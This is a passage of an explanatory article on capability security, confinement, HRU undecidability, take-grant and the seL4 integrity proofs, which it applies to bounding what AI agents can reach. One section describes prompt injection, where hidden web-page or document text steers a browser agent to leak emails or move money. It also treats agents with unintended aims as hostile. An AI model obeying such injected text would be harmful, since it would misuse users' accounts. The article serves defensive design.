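# Limiting what software agents can ever reach: capability security, confinement and authority invariants

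## What does it mean to bound a program's authority?

Under capability-based security, a program can act on a file, a device or another program only if it holds a capability for it. A capability is an unforgeable reference to an object together with the right to use that object in stated ways. Most everyday systems instead attach rights to a user account, and every program the user starts can use all of them. Researchers have studied capability systems since the 1960s, largely to contain faulty or malicious software, and developers now apply the same ideas to AI agents that browse the web and act for their users.

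Bounding a program's authority means setting a limit in advance on what the program can cause, and building the system so that the program cannot change that limit. The limit must hold whatever code the program contains. Testing gives weaker assurance, because a tester sees a program behave well on some inputs and infers that it will behave well on others.

### Subjects, objects and the access matrix

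Security researchers call anything that acts a subject, and anything a subject acts on an object. A running program is a subject and a file is an object. A program can also be an object, because other programs send it requests. Lampson (1971), in *Protection*, set out the rights in a system as a table, the access matrix, with a row for each subject, a column for each object, and in each cell the operations that the subject may perform on the object. Miller, Yee and Shapiro (2003), in *Capability Myths Demolished*, give a small example with three users and three files:

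| | /etc/passwd | /u/markm/foo | /etc/motd |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alice | read | write | none |
| Bob | read | none | read |
| Carol | read | write | read |

Most cells are empty in a real system, so designers store the table in pieces. They can keep each column with its object, as an access control list of who may do what to it, or each row with its subject, as a list of capabilities. *Programming Semantics for Multiprogrammed Computations* (Dennis and Van Horn, 1966) presents a design for a supervisor, the core program that runs many users' computations side by side. *Early Capability Architectures* (Levy, 1984) credits Dennis and Van Horn with the word "capability". In their design, each computation runs inside a "sphere of protection" defined by a capability list, or C-list. Each entry in the list points to an object and states the permitted uses, which for a segment of memory might be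 reading, reading and writing, or execution. To use an entry, the program gives its index number, and the supervisor looks up the rest. A program can give any number, but it gets no access unless the list has an entry for that number.

Rows and columns hold the same cells, but Miller and colleagues reject the common view that this makes the two arrangements equivalent, because the table is a snapshot that leaves out the rules by which cells change. *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) shows why those rules matter by asking whether there is any way that someone named O'Hara could access file X. The answer depends on O'Hara's cell, but also on whether O'Hara can change the specification of who may access X, whether O'Hara can change who may change it, and so on. Lampson's rules allow such chains, because a subject with "owner" access to a file can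 add rights over that file to anyone's row, and a subject whose right carries a "copy flag" can pass the right on. A bound on authority is therefore a claim about every table the system could ever reach.

### Opening a file in two styles

Unix, the operating system family from which Linux and macOS descend, happens to contain both styles of access. Miller and Shapiro (2003), in *Paradigm Regained*, compare two commands that each copy one file to another. The first is:

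`cp foo.txt bar.txt`

The shell, which is the program that reads what the user types, hands `cp` two strings of characters. A string is only a name and carries no right to anything. `cp` passes each name to the operating system with a request to open the file, and the operating system checks whether the user who started `cp` may open a file of that name. For this to work with whatever names the user might type, `cp` has to run with the user's rights over all of the user's files. The job involves two files, and the program can reach thousands. The second command is:

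`cat < foo.txt > bar.txt`

Here the shell opens both files before `cat` begins and gives it two file descriptors, which are small numbers that index a table in the operating system's kernel. `cat` reads from one and writes to the other without needing either file's name. On ordinary Unix, `cat` still runs with all the user's rights, but it doesn't need them for this job. If the system took those rights away, a bug or malicious code in `cat` could only misuse the contents of `foo.txt` and spoil `bar.txt`. File descriptors are very nearly capabilities, but Miller and colleagues don't count them as full capabilities because an access control list governs the channel through which one process passes a descriptor to another.

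The same paper calls the power that `cp` relies on ambient authority. A program has this power because of who runs it, and can use it by naming a resource, without presenting a capability. Ambient authority is hard to reconcile with the principle of least privilege, under which every program should run with only the rights its task requires. Miller and Shapiro's example is the card game Solitaire, which needs a window, the user's mouse clicks and perhaps one file for a saved game. On the common systems of 2003, the operating system's rules also allowed it to read the user's email and send it to a stranger.

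### Hardy's compiler

Solitaire would have to be malicious to do that, but ambient authority can also make a correct, well-meant program cause damage. Norm Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* (1988) shows this with a story he calls "nearly true", from the timesharing company Tymshare.

Tymshare kept a compiler in a directory named SYSX. The compiler recorded statistics about the use of language features in a file there, (SYSX)STAT, so the staff gave it a "home files license", which let it write files in its own directory. The company's billing records were in the same directory, in (SYSX)BILL. Users of the compiler could name a file to receive debugging output, and one user who had learned the name of the billing file gave that name. The operating system let the compiler open the file because the compiler had the license, and the debugging output overwrote the billing records.

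Hardy considers the obvious fixes and finds each inadequate. The compiler cannot refuse file names in other directories, because users have good reasons to send output there. It cannot refuse the directory SYSX either, because some users may have legitimate access to it, and the name did not exist when the programmers wrote that part of the code. Banning the name (SYSX)BILL would leave the other sensitive files exposed, and the ban would need revision with every new one. Tymshare added a system call that let the compiler state whether it was acting under its own license or under the user's rights. But some applications soon needed more than two such "hats", and there were kinds of access other than access to files. The last time Hardy wrote out the conditions for opening a file, they took fourteen "and"s and "or"s.

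In Hardy's diagnosis, the compiler "serves two masters" and cannot keep their authority separate. The user supplied the file's name, the license supplied the right to write to it, and the operating system combined the two when the compiler requested the file.

A capability system never separates a reference to a file from the authority to use it. Whoever installs the compiler gives it a capability to the statistics file. A user who wants debugging output gives the compiler a capability to the output file instead of only its name. A user with no capability to the billing file cannot pass one on, and the compiler does not have one either, so the request that destroyed the records can no longer be made, and nobody has to write a check to prevent it.

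The remedy eliminates the case in which one party names an object and another party's right is used to open it, but it doesn't prevent every mistake. Miller and colleagues point out that no security model stops people from writing bad programs, and that a program which takes a name from a client and tries every key it owns until one fits is confused again. A compiler that mixed up its two capabilities could still write debugging output into the statistics file.

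### Four ways to obtain a reference

Hardy's remedy works only if the user has no other way of getting hold of the billing file. An object-capability system is one in which holding a reference is the only way to act on an object, and references pass only along existing references. Miller (2006), in *Robust Composition*, lists every way in which a program B can come to hold a reference to an object C:

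- Initial conditions: B already holds the reference at the moment the analysis begins.
- Parenthood: B creates C, and at that moment B alone holds a reference to it.
- Endowment: some program A, which already holds a reference to C, creates B and includes that reference in B's starting state.
- Introduction: B and C both exist, and a program A that holds references to both sends B a message containing its reference to C.

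The most important rule is introduction, by which A can give B access to C only if A can already reach both. To keep A from sharing anything with B, an administrator therefore need only ensure that no chain of references leads from A to B. Two groups of objects will stay separate permanently if no reference connects them and no third party can reach both, a principle Miller calls "only connectivity begets connectivity".

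This reasoning fails if there is a fifth way to gain access. In the programming language C++, a program can turn an integer into a pointer, so it can create a reference by guessing an address. Java lets programs share changeable global variables, through which two objects can communicate even if neither holds a reference to the other. Some systems represent a capability as a long secret number, so any channel that carries data can also carry capabilities. Miller and colleagues note that most capability systems avoid this because the kernel or the language keeps references and data apart.

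Even a system without those faults has limits. In Miller's model, only knowledge limits access to data, so a program that can work out the number 7, or somebody's private key, has it. If a bank's website accepts a password, a program that has learned the password and can reach the site gains access to the account without breaking any rule about references. The model also treats the outside world as something that devices connect to "by unexplained means", so its rules govern which programs may use a network card but not what happens at the far end of the cable.

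### Permission, authority and what a guarantee rests on

A permission is an operation that a program can perform directly with what it holds now. Authority is everything the program can bring about, directly or through the actions of other programs. Miller and Shapiro illustrate the difference with the password file in the table above. Suppose program A may read the file and program B may not, but A sends B a copy of the text whenever the file changes. B then has the authority to read the file without having permission to. Limiting a program's permissions therefore does not necessarily limit its effects, and Miller and Shapiro observe that nobody has settled which of the two "least privilege" is supposed to minimise. In *Permission and Authority Revisited*, Drossopoulou, Noble and colleagues (2016) later proposed formal definitions of both terms for a small programming language, along with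 bounds on what a program holds now and what it could eventually hold.

Whether B will gain some authority depends on how every program in between behaves, and in general nobody can predict that. An analyst can still compute a safe bound, which gives either a reliable "no" or a "maybe", meaning only that the analysis could not rule out B gaining the authority.

To guarantee that a program can never reach something, we need an invariant, a property that is true at the start and that every possible step preserves, so it stays true after any number of steps. In chess, for example, a bishop that starts on a dark square stays on dark squares for the whole game, because a diagonal move never changes the square's colour. We can be sure of this without looking at a single game. But the invariant is coarse, since it doesn't determine which dark squares the bishop will reach or what it will capture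 there.

The bishop argument assumes that the players follow the rules, and a guarantee about a computer system likewise assumes that whatever enforces the system's rules works correctly. The trusted base is the people, code and hardware that must behave correctly for a guarantee to hold. On a conventional shared computer, Miller includes the kernel, the administrator accounts and the administrators themselves, and calls this the "Achilles heel" of any centralised system. Mathematical proof can reduce the need to trust the software, as it has for seL4, a small capability-based kernel, but it can't stop an administrator from giving away a password.

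Every action that has an effect must also pass through the mechanism that checks it. Saltzer and Schroeder's design principle of complete mediation applies this to objects, requiring the system to check every access to every object for authority. If a program can write directly to the disk, the rights on individual files don't protect those files from that program. Information can also leak through less obvious channels, such as the timing of a program's work. Lampson called the task of closing these channels the confinement problem.

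### AI agents and prompt injection

A language model takes in text and produces text, so it cannot send an email or delete a file by itself. To make an agent, developers use an ordinary program to connect the model to a set of tools. The program gives the model a task and a description of each tool, then scans the output for requests in an agreed format, such as one to send a given message to a given address. When it finds a request, it runs the corresponding function (a tool call), adds the result to the model's next input, and repeats the cycle until the task is done. If the model has no other outlet, every effect has to go through this program, which makes it a natural place for complete mediation.

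Much of the text that an AI agent's tools return was written by strangers. Prompt injection is text, placed in material the agent reads, that steers it towards someone else's goal. An attacker might hide commands in a web page in text that people cannot see. Such commands could tell an agent to share the user's emails or empty a bank account (Fortune, 2025). After OpenAI launched its Atlas browser in October 2025, security researchers showed that a few words hidden in a Google Doc could change what the browser's agent did.

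Developers train models to resist prompt injection and add filters. Both help, but neither gives a guarantee. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) reports that the most effective real attacks increasingly resemble social engineering, the manipulation of people into doing what an attacker wants, which makes them hard to catch by searching for suspicious strings. In a December 2025 post quoted by Fortune, OpenAI had already written that the problem is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'", although it sells the product in question and had a commercial reason to be more optimistic.

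An agent working inside a user's logged-in browser is in much the same position as Hardy's compiler. It can take an instruction from a stranger's page and carry it out with the authority of the user's accounts. The agent is more exposed than the compiler, which accepted one file name from its user. A language model receives its instructions and the content it reads as a single stream of text, so an outsider may end up supplying the whole plan of action.

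A careful designer therefore assumes that any tool call may be hostile. The formal literature on access control has long treated programs in general this way, and the assumption implies no judgement about whether a particular model is well behaved. It covers an agent under an attacker's influence, one that has misunderstood its task, and one whose training has left it with aims nobody intended.

Suppose an adversary chooses every tool call an agent makes, in any order, for as long as the agent runs, and the agent also creates new programs and passes references to them. Can a bound on what the agent can reach hold for every such sequence of actions? If so, which harms would it rule out, and which would still be possible?

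## Why can the bound hold for any number of actions?

A bound on what a program can reach holds after any number of actions if it is an invariant, meaning that it is true at the start and every permitted action preserves it. This follows by induction. The first action preserves the bound, so the second starts from a state where the bound holds, and so on. The bound holds whichever permitted actions the program takes, even if an adversary chooses them all. The analyst has to check each kind of action only once, and a system usually has only a few kinds, although they can be combined into an unlimited number of sequences.

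### Checks that can fail each time

A filter that inspects every action gives a different kind of protection. If it fails on each action with probability *p*, independently of the other actions, the chance that it gets through *n* actions without failing is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, so the chance of at least one failure is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

| Chance of failure per action | 100 actions | 1,000 actions | 10,000 actions |
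|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 9.5% | 63% | 99.995% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.1% | 1% | 9.5% |

A filter that fails a hundred times less often allows about a hundred times as many actions for the same risk, but a failure still becomes almost certain if the agent runs for long enough. Real failures aren't independent, so the formula is only a rough guide. A filter that always misses a particular trick might work for a year of ordinary use and then fail the first time someone who knows the trick tries it.

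A guarantee based on an invariant can fail too, if the kernel has a bug or an administrator handed out the wrong reference at the start. A longer run gives an attacker more time to find such a flaw but doesn't create it, although random memory errors do become more likely with time. If the assumptions are true, the chance of crossing the bound is zero however many actions the program takes. The bound limits what a program can reach but not how often it uses that access, so a capability to make ten-dollar payments could still empty an account unless something also limits the total.

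### An agent, a helper and a bank

Suppose a user gives an AI agent a single reference, to a helper program that edits documents. The helper holds a single reference, to a file. The user also has a payments program, which holds a reference to a bank account. Those are all the references in the system:

`agent → helper → file`

`payments program → bank`

To show that the agent never reaches the bank, put the agent, the helper, the file and anything they ever create in one group, and the payments program, the bank and anything they create in another. The invariant is that no reference leads from either group to the other. Miller's four ways of obtaining a reference are the only steps that could break it:

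- Initial conditions: the two lines above show every reference at the start, and none crosses between the groups.
- Parenthood: a program that the agent creates joins the agent's group, and nobody in the other group holds a reference to it. The bank already exists, so the agent can't obtain it by creating it.
- Endowment: any references that the agent gives the new program lead to members of the agent's own group.
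- Introduction: a program in either group holds references only to members of that group, so any introduction it makes adds a reference inside the group.

A program can also drop a reference or store it elsewhere, which adds no new connection. Every possible step therefore preserves the invariant, so the bank stays out of reach permanently, whatever code the agent and the helper contain and however many programs they create. The analyst's answer for the file is "maybe", because the helper could pass its file reference to the agent but might never do so.

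Now suppose the user wants the helper to fetch invoices, and gives it a reference to the payments program. The arrows now lead from the agent to the helper, then to the payments program, then to the bank. The helper can create a small object to receive a reply and send a reference to that object with its request, which is how Miller models an ordinary call and return. The payments program then holds references to both the reply object and the bank, so it can pass the bank reference to the reply object. The agent may therefore be able to reach the bank, which was impossible before the user added the extra reference.

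The same happens if the new reference points the other way, from the payments program to the helper. The payments program again holds references to both the helper and the bank, so it can send the helper a reference to the bank. The direction of the connecting reference therefore doesn't affect which groups might eventually merge.

An analyst who knows how the payments program behaves can sometimes give a more definite answer than "maybe". Miller observes that two nearly separate groups of objects can become further connected only through the actions of the objects that bridge them. If the payments program is the only bridge, and its code never gives out the bank reference, the agent can't obtain that reference, even if every other program is hostile. Miller's example is the caretaker, a small program that forwards requests to an object until the caretaker's owner switches it off. A calculation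 from the arrows alone has to allow for the caretaker handing over that object, although its programmer wrote it to prevent this. Ignoring the behaviour of such programs also led some researchers to conclude that capability systems can't confine a program.

In this example, the user added the extra reference from outside. The induction covers everything the programs do among themselves from a given starting point. When somebody outside adds a reference, the analyst has to work out the bound again from the new starting point.

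### A general question with no general answer

The bank example was easy to analyse because the rules for passing references are so simple. Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman (1976), in *Protection in Operating Systems*, studied the same problem for a much wider range of rules. In their model, a protection system consists of an access matrix and a finite list of commands that change it. A command has parameters, a condition and a body. For example, this command lets the owner of a file give someone else the right to read it:

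`command SHARE(giver, receiver, document)`

`if own in (giver, document)`

`then enter read into (receiver, document)`

The condition can test whether certain rights are present in certain cells, but not whether they are absent. The body is a fixed series of steps without loops. Each step enters a right into a cell, deletes a right from a cell, or creates or destroys a subject or an object.

Harrison and colleagues then ask whether, from a given starting matrix, any sequence of commands could enter a given right into a cell that didn't contain it. They call this the safety question, and they call such an event a leak. A leak need not be harmful, because an owner who deliberately shares a file also causes one. To get a useful answer, the analyst first removes the owner and any other trusted subjects from the matrix, and then asks whether the remaining subjects could spread the right further.

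Their main theorem is that the safety question is undecidable, meaning that no algorithm can answer it correctly for every protection system and starting matrix. The proof uses the Turing machine, an idealised computer that reads and writes symbols on an endless tape. The machine is always in one of a finite number of states, with its head over one cell of the tape. The state and the symbol under the head determine what the machine writes, which state it enters next and whether the head moves left or right. Logicians had known since the 1930s that no algorithm can decide, for every such machine, whether it will ever enter a particular final state.

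Harrison and colleagues show how to build any Turing machine out of access rights. Each cell of the tape becomes a subject. The symbol in the cell becomes a right that the subject has over itself, and the subject under the head has a further right over itself that stands for the machine's state. Each subject owns the next one, which keeps the cells in order, and the last has a right called "end". If the tape reads W, X, Y, Z and the machine is in state q with its head over the second cell, the matrix looks like this:

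| | s1 | s2 | s3 | s4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| s1 | W | own | | |
| s2 | | X, q | own | |
| s3 | | | Y | own |
| s4 | | | | Z, end |

Suppose a machine in state q that reads X must write Y, enter state p and move left. The matching command takes two subjects and runs only if the first owns the second and the second has the rights q and X over itself. It replaces the second subject's q and X with Y, and adds p to the first subject's rights over itself. In the table, s1 would then have W and p over itself, and s2 would have Y over itself. If the head moves right past the end of the used tape, a different command creates a new subject to serve as the next cell, so the matrix can grow without limit.

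At most one command applies at any moment, so the protection system copies the machine step for step. The right that stands for the final state leaks if and only if the machine enters that state. An algorithm that could decide safety for every protection system could therefore decide whether every Turing machine enters its final state, which is impossible. The problem remains even when the commands are fixed. By copying a universal Turing machine, which can imitate all the others, Harrison and colleagues obtain one set of commands for which no algorithm can decide safety from every starting matrix.

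### Restrictions that make safety decidable

Harrison and colleagues also found a restricted case that an algorithm can decide. They call a system mono-operational if the body of every command contains just one step. A command can then create a subject or enter a right, but not both, so each new subject starts out identical to any other new subject. Creating many achieves no more than creating one. This limits the length of the shortest sequence of commands that leads to a leak, and an algorithm can try every sequence up to that length.

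Tripunitara and Li, in *The Foundational work of Harrison-Ruzzo-Ullman Revisited*, found a mistake in this proof, which several textbooks had copied. The original argument wrongly assumes that commands which delete rights or destroy objects can't help produce a leak. The original paper's definition counts a leak whenever a right enters a cell that lacked it just beforehand, so deleting a right and then restoring it is a leak. They supplied a corrected proof, and the result stands.

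The result has little practical use, and Harrison and colleagues themselves called mono-operational systems "not terribly realistic". Even creating a file in Unix falls outside the definition, because the system must both create the file and record who owns it.

Other restrictions help less than one might expect. If commands can't create files or programs, the matrix has a fixed size and a finite number of possible contents, so an algorithm could in principle decide safety by examining them all. But Harrison and colleagues prove that this version is complete for polynomial space, which puts it among the hardest problems a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, and it probably takes exponential time. Forbidding the removal of rights isn't enough either. Purdue University's lecture notes *The Harrison-Ruzzo-Ullman Model* list safety as undecidable even for monotonic systems,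 in which rights only accumulate.

### The take-grant model

Another response is to fix one small set of rules and study only the systems that use it. Snyder (1980), in *Theft and Conspiracy in the Take-Grant Protection Model*, describes the take-grant model as a reaction to the undecidability result. The model represents a system as a graph, in which an arrow from one node to another carries a label listing rights. Subjects can act and objects are passive. Besides ordinary rights such as reading, there are two special rights, take and grant, and the graph can change in only four ways:

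- Take: a subject with the take right over a node can copy to itself any right that the node has.
- Grant: a subject with the grant right over a node can copy to that node any right that the subject has.
- Create: a subject can create a new node and give itself any rights over it.
- Remove: a subject can give up rights that it has over another node.

A short example from Snyder's paper shows that rights can travel further than the labels suggest. With the agent, the helper and the file as the nodes, and a read right as the one that travels, it starts with two arrows. The agent has the grant right over the helper, and the helper has the read right over the file. The agent can give rights to the helper but apparently can't get any back. It gets one back in four steps:

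| Step | New right in the graph |
|---|---|
| The agent creates a mailbox | agent has take and grant over the mailbox |
| The agent grants a right to the helper | helper has grant over the mailbox |
| The helper grants a right to the mailbox | mailbox has read over the file |
| The agent takes a right from the mailbox | agent has read over the file |

Two subjects joined by a take or grant arrow can always do something like this if they cooperate. In *The Sharing of Rights and Information in a Capability-Based Protection System*, Bishop defines an island as a set of subjects connected by take or grant arrows in either direction, directly or through one another, with no connected subject left out. Any member of an island can obtain any right that another member has. If the graph contains only subjects, a subject can eventually gain a right over a target exactly when a member of its island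 already has that right.

A passive object between two subjects can't take or grant rights itself, so whether rights can pass through it depends on the subjects' rights over it. If one subject has the grant right and the other has the take right, the first can put rights in and the second can take them out. If both have only the grant right, rights can't pass through, because neither subject can take them out. Bishop lists all the arrow patterns, called bridges, that let rights pass between islands, and proves by induction on the number of rule applications that rights can't cross in any other way.

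Lipton and Snyder proved in 1977 that an algorithm can answer the question in linear time, so a graph twice the size takes about twice as long to analyse. This holds even though subjects can create new nodes without limit, which is what let the matrix act as an endless tape in the undecidability proof. Under the take-grant rules, a new node is connected only to its creator, so it can't join two parts of the graph that weren't already linked. An analyst therefore only has to search the initial graph.

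This calculation assumes that every subject cooperates in spreading the right. Snyder also studied theft, in which a subject gains a right even though nobody who started with it grants it to anyone. Theft is possible only if the thief can get the take right over a node that has that right. In the mailbox example, nobody has the take right over the helper, so the agent can't read the file unless the helper grants the read right. Snyder worked out the smallest number of subjects that must act for a right to reach a given node. In the example, that number is two, because both the agent and the helper must act. If an attacker might control any of the programs, a designer should rely on the calculation that assumes full cooperation.

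### A fixed upper bound

In *Verified Protection Model of the seL4 Microkernel*, Elkaduwe, Klein and Elphinstone use a variant of these rules to describe how rights spread in seL4. Their model has four rights: read, write, grant and create. It leaves out the take rule, so rights move only when a sender passes them on. A program needs the create right to make anything new.

To find the bound, the analyst keeps only the arrows that carry the grant right. They treat each of these arrows as a two-way link, follow chains of links to any length, and count each node as linked to itself. This symmetric, transitive and reflexive closure divides the system into separate groups, which Elkaduwe and colleagues call subsystems. The links must run both ways because a program that holds a grant capability to itself can pass that capability along an arrow, and the receiver can then grant rights back.

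The proof goes through the model's seven operations. Reading, writing and doing nothing leave everyone's rights unchanged. Removing a capability and revoking a set of capabilities only take rights away. Creating a node connects it to others only through its creator. Granting a right can connect two nodes directly, but only if they were already connected, perhaps indirectly, through the program granting it. So no operation joins two existing nodes from different groups, and by induction no sequence of operations does. The proof takes about 2,000 lines in Isabelle/HOL, a program that checks mathematical proofs.

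A further theorem limits the rights each subsystem can have over the others. If a subsystem starts with no more than certain rights over an existing node, it will never have more than those rights over that node, even if the subsystem grows. In an example with two subsystems, the programs in one initially have at most read and write access to one node of the other and no access to a second node. Both limits hold in every later state.

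Suppose the agent and the helper form one subsystem and the payments program another, and only the payments program can access the bank account. If the user gives the helper a write capability to the payments program, the two subsystems stay separate, because write access carries data but not rights. The agent's side will never hold more than write access to the payments program, and will never hold a capability to the bank. If the user adds the grant right to that capability, the subsystems merge, and the bound no longer rules out the agent's side getting a capability to the bank. Either way, the calculation doesn't rule out the payments program making a payment because the helper asked for one.

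The bound can be too pessimistic. In a small, static system where no program can create anything or grant rights to itself, some links work in only one direction, and the closure includes transfers that could never happen. These extra transfers can cause false alarms, but they can't make an unsafe system look safe. More seriously, the bound excludes nothing within a group. If a designer connects every program to every other by grant links, the whole system is one group and the bound is useless.

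Elkaduwe and colleagues proved their theorems about a model of the kernel's rules, and a separate proof has to connect such a model to the running code. In *seL4 Enforces Integrity*, Sewell, Winwood and colleagues later proved an upper bound on how far authority can spread for the kernel's C implementation.

### What undecidability implies for a designer

Harrison and colleagues compared their theorem with a known result about grammars, the formal rules that define programming languages. No algorithm can decide for every grammar whether it allows a text with two different readings. Language designers therefore choose grammars that pass a simple test, which guarantees that they are unambiguous. Harrison and colleagues wrote that people who verify operating systems must likewise consider restricted or individual cases. Miller and Shapiro argue that the 1976 paper shows only that it is "depressingly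 easy" to design rules under which nobody can calculate how far rights will spread. They complain that readers often take it to mean that nobody can ever calculate this, and they point to at least three systems for which researchers have shown that safety is decidable.

A designer who wants a guarantee should therefore choose simple rules for passing rights, and accept that some policies become harder to express. Under the take-grant rules, for example, a subject can't give a right to one member of its island without making it available to the rest. To enforce such a limit, the designer has to remove the links that carry rights or put a trusted program between the subjects.

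A similar mistake appears in recent work on AI agents. *SoK* (2025), a survey of how agents are authorised to act, notes that an agent builds its plan at run time from the text it reads. The survey equates predicting whether the agent will take a given sensitive action with the halting problem, the question of whether an arbitrary program ever stops, and concludes that this "renders risk pre-quantification impossible". No general method can predict what an arbitrary program will do, but a bound on references doesn't need such a prediction, and the proof about the bank didn't use one.

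In the survey's example, an agent with permission to read a user's email could summarise meeting notes or search for password-reset links. If the rules for passing references are simple and no chain of references leads to the tool that sends email, an analyst can be sure the agent will never obtain that tool. But reading the notes and finding the links require the same capability, so no bound on references can allow one and forbid the other.

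## Has the bound been proved for a real operating system?

Researchers have proved such a bound for seL4, a kernel that has been in use for over a decade, and the proof extends to its C code. Proofs about earlier systems covered only a model of the rules, so an error in the code could still break the bound. In every case, the bound also depends on what each program holds at the start, and the designers of the earlier systems concentrated on checking that.

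### Checking a program before it starts

KeyKOS was a mainframe operating system that originated at Tymshare, the company in Hardy's story about the compiler. Its designers called capabilities "keys", and the kernel stored them separately from data so that no program could forge one.

Suppose a user wants to run a vendor's program on confidential data. The user doesn't want the program to pass the data to the vendor, and the vendor doesn't want the user to see the code. Hardy (1986), in *Computer security system*, a US patent, describes a mechanism for this called a factory:

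1. The vendor installs the program in a factory, along with any keys that the program will start with.
2. The vendor seals the factory, and afterwards holds only a special, limited kind of key to it.
3. The user lists the keys that they are willing to let the program have, and asks whether the factory contains any others. The answer leaves out "sensory" keys, which let a program read things but not alter them.
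4. If there are no others, the user has the factory start a copy of the program and gives it the data.

The new program starts with only what the factory and the user gave it. By Miller's rules, it can get further references only by creating objects or through programs it can already reach. If its starting keys give it no way to alter anything the vendor can see, it has no reference through which to send the data out. The user can check this without reading the vendor's code.

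EROS, a redesign of KeyKOS, has a component called the constructor that does the factory's job. Heiser (2002) describes EROS's weak capability, which makes any capability fetched through it read-only and weak too. A program with an ordinary read-only capability to a folder might find a capability inside that lets it write to a file. A weak capability keeps access read-only however many links the program follows, so the constructor can approve it without searching everything behind it. The constructor also accepts capabilities that the user has authorised, and capabilities to other constructors whose programs pass the same check.

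Shapiro and Weber (2000), in *Verifying the EROS Confinement Mechanism*, formally modelled a class of capability systems that includes EROS and proved that a program which passes this check at the start stays confined afterwards. But Sewell and colleagues point out that nobody formally connected the model to the EROS code. Shapiro, who designed EROS, accepted this kind of risk. Asked on a mailing list whether the system might have bugs, Shapiro (2005) answered "Certainly", but argued that EROS, unlike POSIX (the standard for Unix-like systems), at least had a definition of correct behaviour to compare the code with.

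### Labels and a policy graph

seL4 is a microkernel, which means that it provides only a few basic services, such as memory protection, access control and messages between programs. File systems and most device drivers run as ordinary programs on top of it. In 2009 its developers completed a proof of functional correctness, which shows that the C code behaves exactly as a formal specification prescribes. But code can follow its specification perfectly while the specification lets rights leak. In 2011 Sewell and colleagues ruled that out by proving two further theorems, integrity and authority confinement.

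The running example is a secure access controller, a device that connects one terminal to either of two networks, A and B, which have different security classifications. No information may flow between A and B. Inside the device, a router carries traffic between the terminal and one of the networks. The router is a complete copy of Linux, whose millions of lines of code nobody could realistically verify. When the user switches networks, a small trusted program, the router manager, shuts the router down, removes all its access, and starts a fresh router connected to the other network.

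A system like this can contain hundreds of thousands of capabilities, so Sewell and colleagues group the objects under a few labels. For example, the router's threads and private memory all get the label "router". The policy is a graph with labels as nodes and each arrow marked with a kind of authority. While the router serves network B, the policy has arrows that let it read and write both B and the terminal's data connection, but it has no arrow from the router to A.

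The arrows use seven types of authority. An endpoint, in this table, is a kernel object through which programs exchange messages.

| Authority | What it allows |
|---|---|
| Read | Reading a region of memory |
| Write | Changing a region of memory |
| Send | Sending messages through an endpoint |
| Receive | Receiving messages from an endpoint |
| Grant | Sending capabilities along with messages |
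| Reset | Resetting an endpoint, which removes programs waiting there |
| Everything | Complete control of the target |

"Everything" covers any authority that doesn't fit the other types. Some of this authority is much weaker than complete control, but treating it as complete control can only make the bound more conservative. Brecknell's *Explaining the seL4 integrity theorems* (2022) presents a newer version with eleven types, in which "Control" replaces "Everything".

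### Which policies the theorems cover

Some policies can't bound anything. If a policy lets one program take complete control of another, for instance, separating the two achieves nothing. Sewell and colleagues therefore require the policy to be well-formed for the subject, meaning the component that is acting at the moment. This imposes four conditions:

- The subject doesn't have Everything authority over any other label.
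- The subject has every kind of authority over itself.
- If one label can grant through an endpoint and another can receive from it, each has Everything authority over the other.
- If an interrupt (a signal from a hardware device) can send a message to a label, the subject may send to that label too.

The condition on interrupts is there because an interrupt can arrive while the subject is running, and its message then counts in the model as the subject's own action.

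The next step connects the policy to the actual state of the kernel. Take every authority that exists in a kernel state *s*, and replace each object with its label. The state refines the policy *P* if *P* is well-formed and contains every arrow that results:

`refines(P, s)`: *P* is well-formed, and every authority in *s* appears in *P*

Some authority comes from sources other than capabilities. Page tables, which determine what memory each program may use, also give access, and so does a half-finished message. For speed, the kernel checks a thread's capability when the thread starts to send, and doesn't check it again when the message goes through. A thread waiting to send therefore keeps the authority to send even if it loses the capability in the meantime, so the definition of authority has to include pending sends.

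### From one system call to a whole run

Programs ask the kernel to do things through system calls. Let *s* be the state before a call and *s′* the state after it. The relation `integrity(P, s, s′)` is true if the policy permits every difference between them. Eight rules define the permitted changes to kernel objects, including these:

- The subject may change anything that carries its own label.
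- Any object may stay the same.
- A thread waiting for a message may receive one and start running again, if the subject has Send authority over the endpoint where the thread is waiting.

Similar rules cover ordinary memory and the kernel's record of which capabilities came from which others. With these definitions, the two theorems are short:

| Theorem | Statement |
|---|---|
| Integrity | If `refines(P, s)`, then `integrity(P, s, s′)` |
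| Authority confinement | If `refines(P, s)`, then `refines(P, s′)` |

A call changes only what the policy lets the subject change, and afterwards no subject holds authority that the policy doesn't include. Both theorems require the running thread to belong to the subject and the kernel's data to meet some consistency conditions, which the earlier correctness proof had already established. Neither theorem has a condition on the program's code.

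To extend the integrity theorem to a long run, Sewell and colleagues proved that the integrity relation is transitive:

`integrity(P, s0, s1)` and `integrity(P, s1, s2)` together imply `integrity(P, s0, s2)`

Some sensible-looking rules limit each call without imposing the same limit on a sequence of calls. For example, if a rule let each call change one file of the program's choice, a thousand compliant calls could change a thousand files. The integrity relation doesn't have this problem because it limits which objects can change and how, with no allowance that resets with each call.

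If the starting state refines the policy, the two theorems together show by induction that every call respects the policy and leaves a state that still refines it. By transitivity, the policy also permits the total difference between the first state and the last, however many calls the subject has made.

Real programs take turns on the processor, however, and a policy that is well-formed for one subject might not be for another. Brecknell explains that in a static system, no component has Control over any other, so the same policy is well-formed for all of them. If the initial state refines that policy, every later state does too, whichever component is running. In a dynamic system, some trusted component can reconfigure others, and somebody has to prove separately that the resulting policy is always well-formed.

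### The router and its manager

The access controller is a dynamic system. Its policy is well-formed for the router, the timer and the program that handles the user's commands, but not for the router manager, which completely controls the router and can access every network.

Suppose the timer runs, then the command program, then the manager, then the router. The theorems limit what can change during the first two turns. They don't apply to the manager's turn, so an analyst has to study the manager's code to work out exactly what state it leaves. If the manager has connected a new router to network A, the analyst writes a new policy with arrows to A instead of B, and the theorems apply again from there.

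The Linux router needs no such study, because even if an attacker took it over completely, it couldn't write to a network that the policy bars it from writing to. Verification effort therefore goes into the small manager. Sewell and colleagues note that their integrity theorem helps there too, because it guarantees that the other components can't interfere with the manager's private data while it works.

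The 2011 theorems were not enough to prove that this device serves its purpose of stopping information flowing between two networks, because integrity limits only changes. Sewell and colleagues left two proofs for later work, one of confidentiality, which limits reading, and one that the device starts in the right state.

### Why a Grant link merges two components

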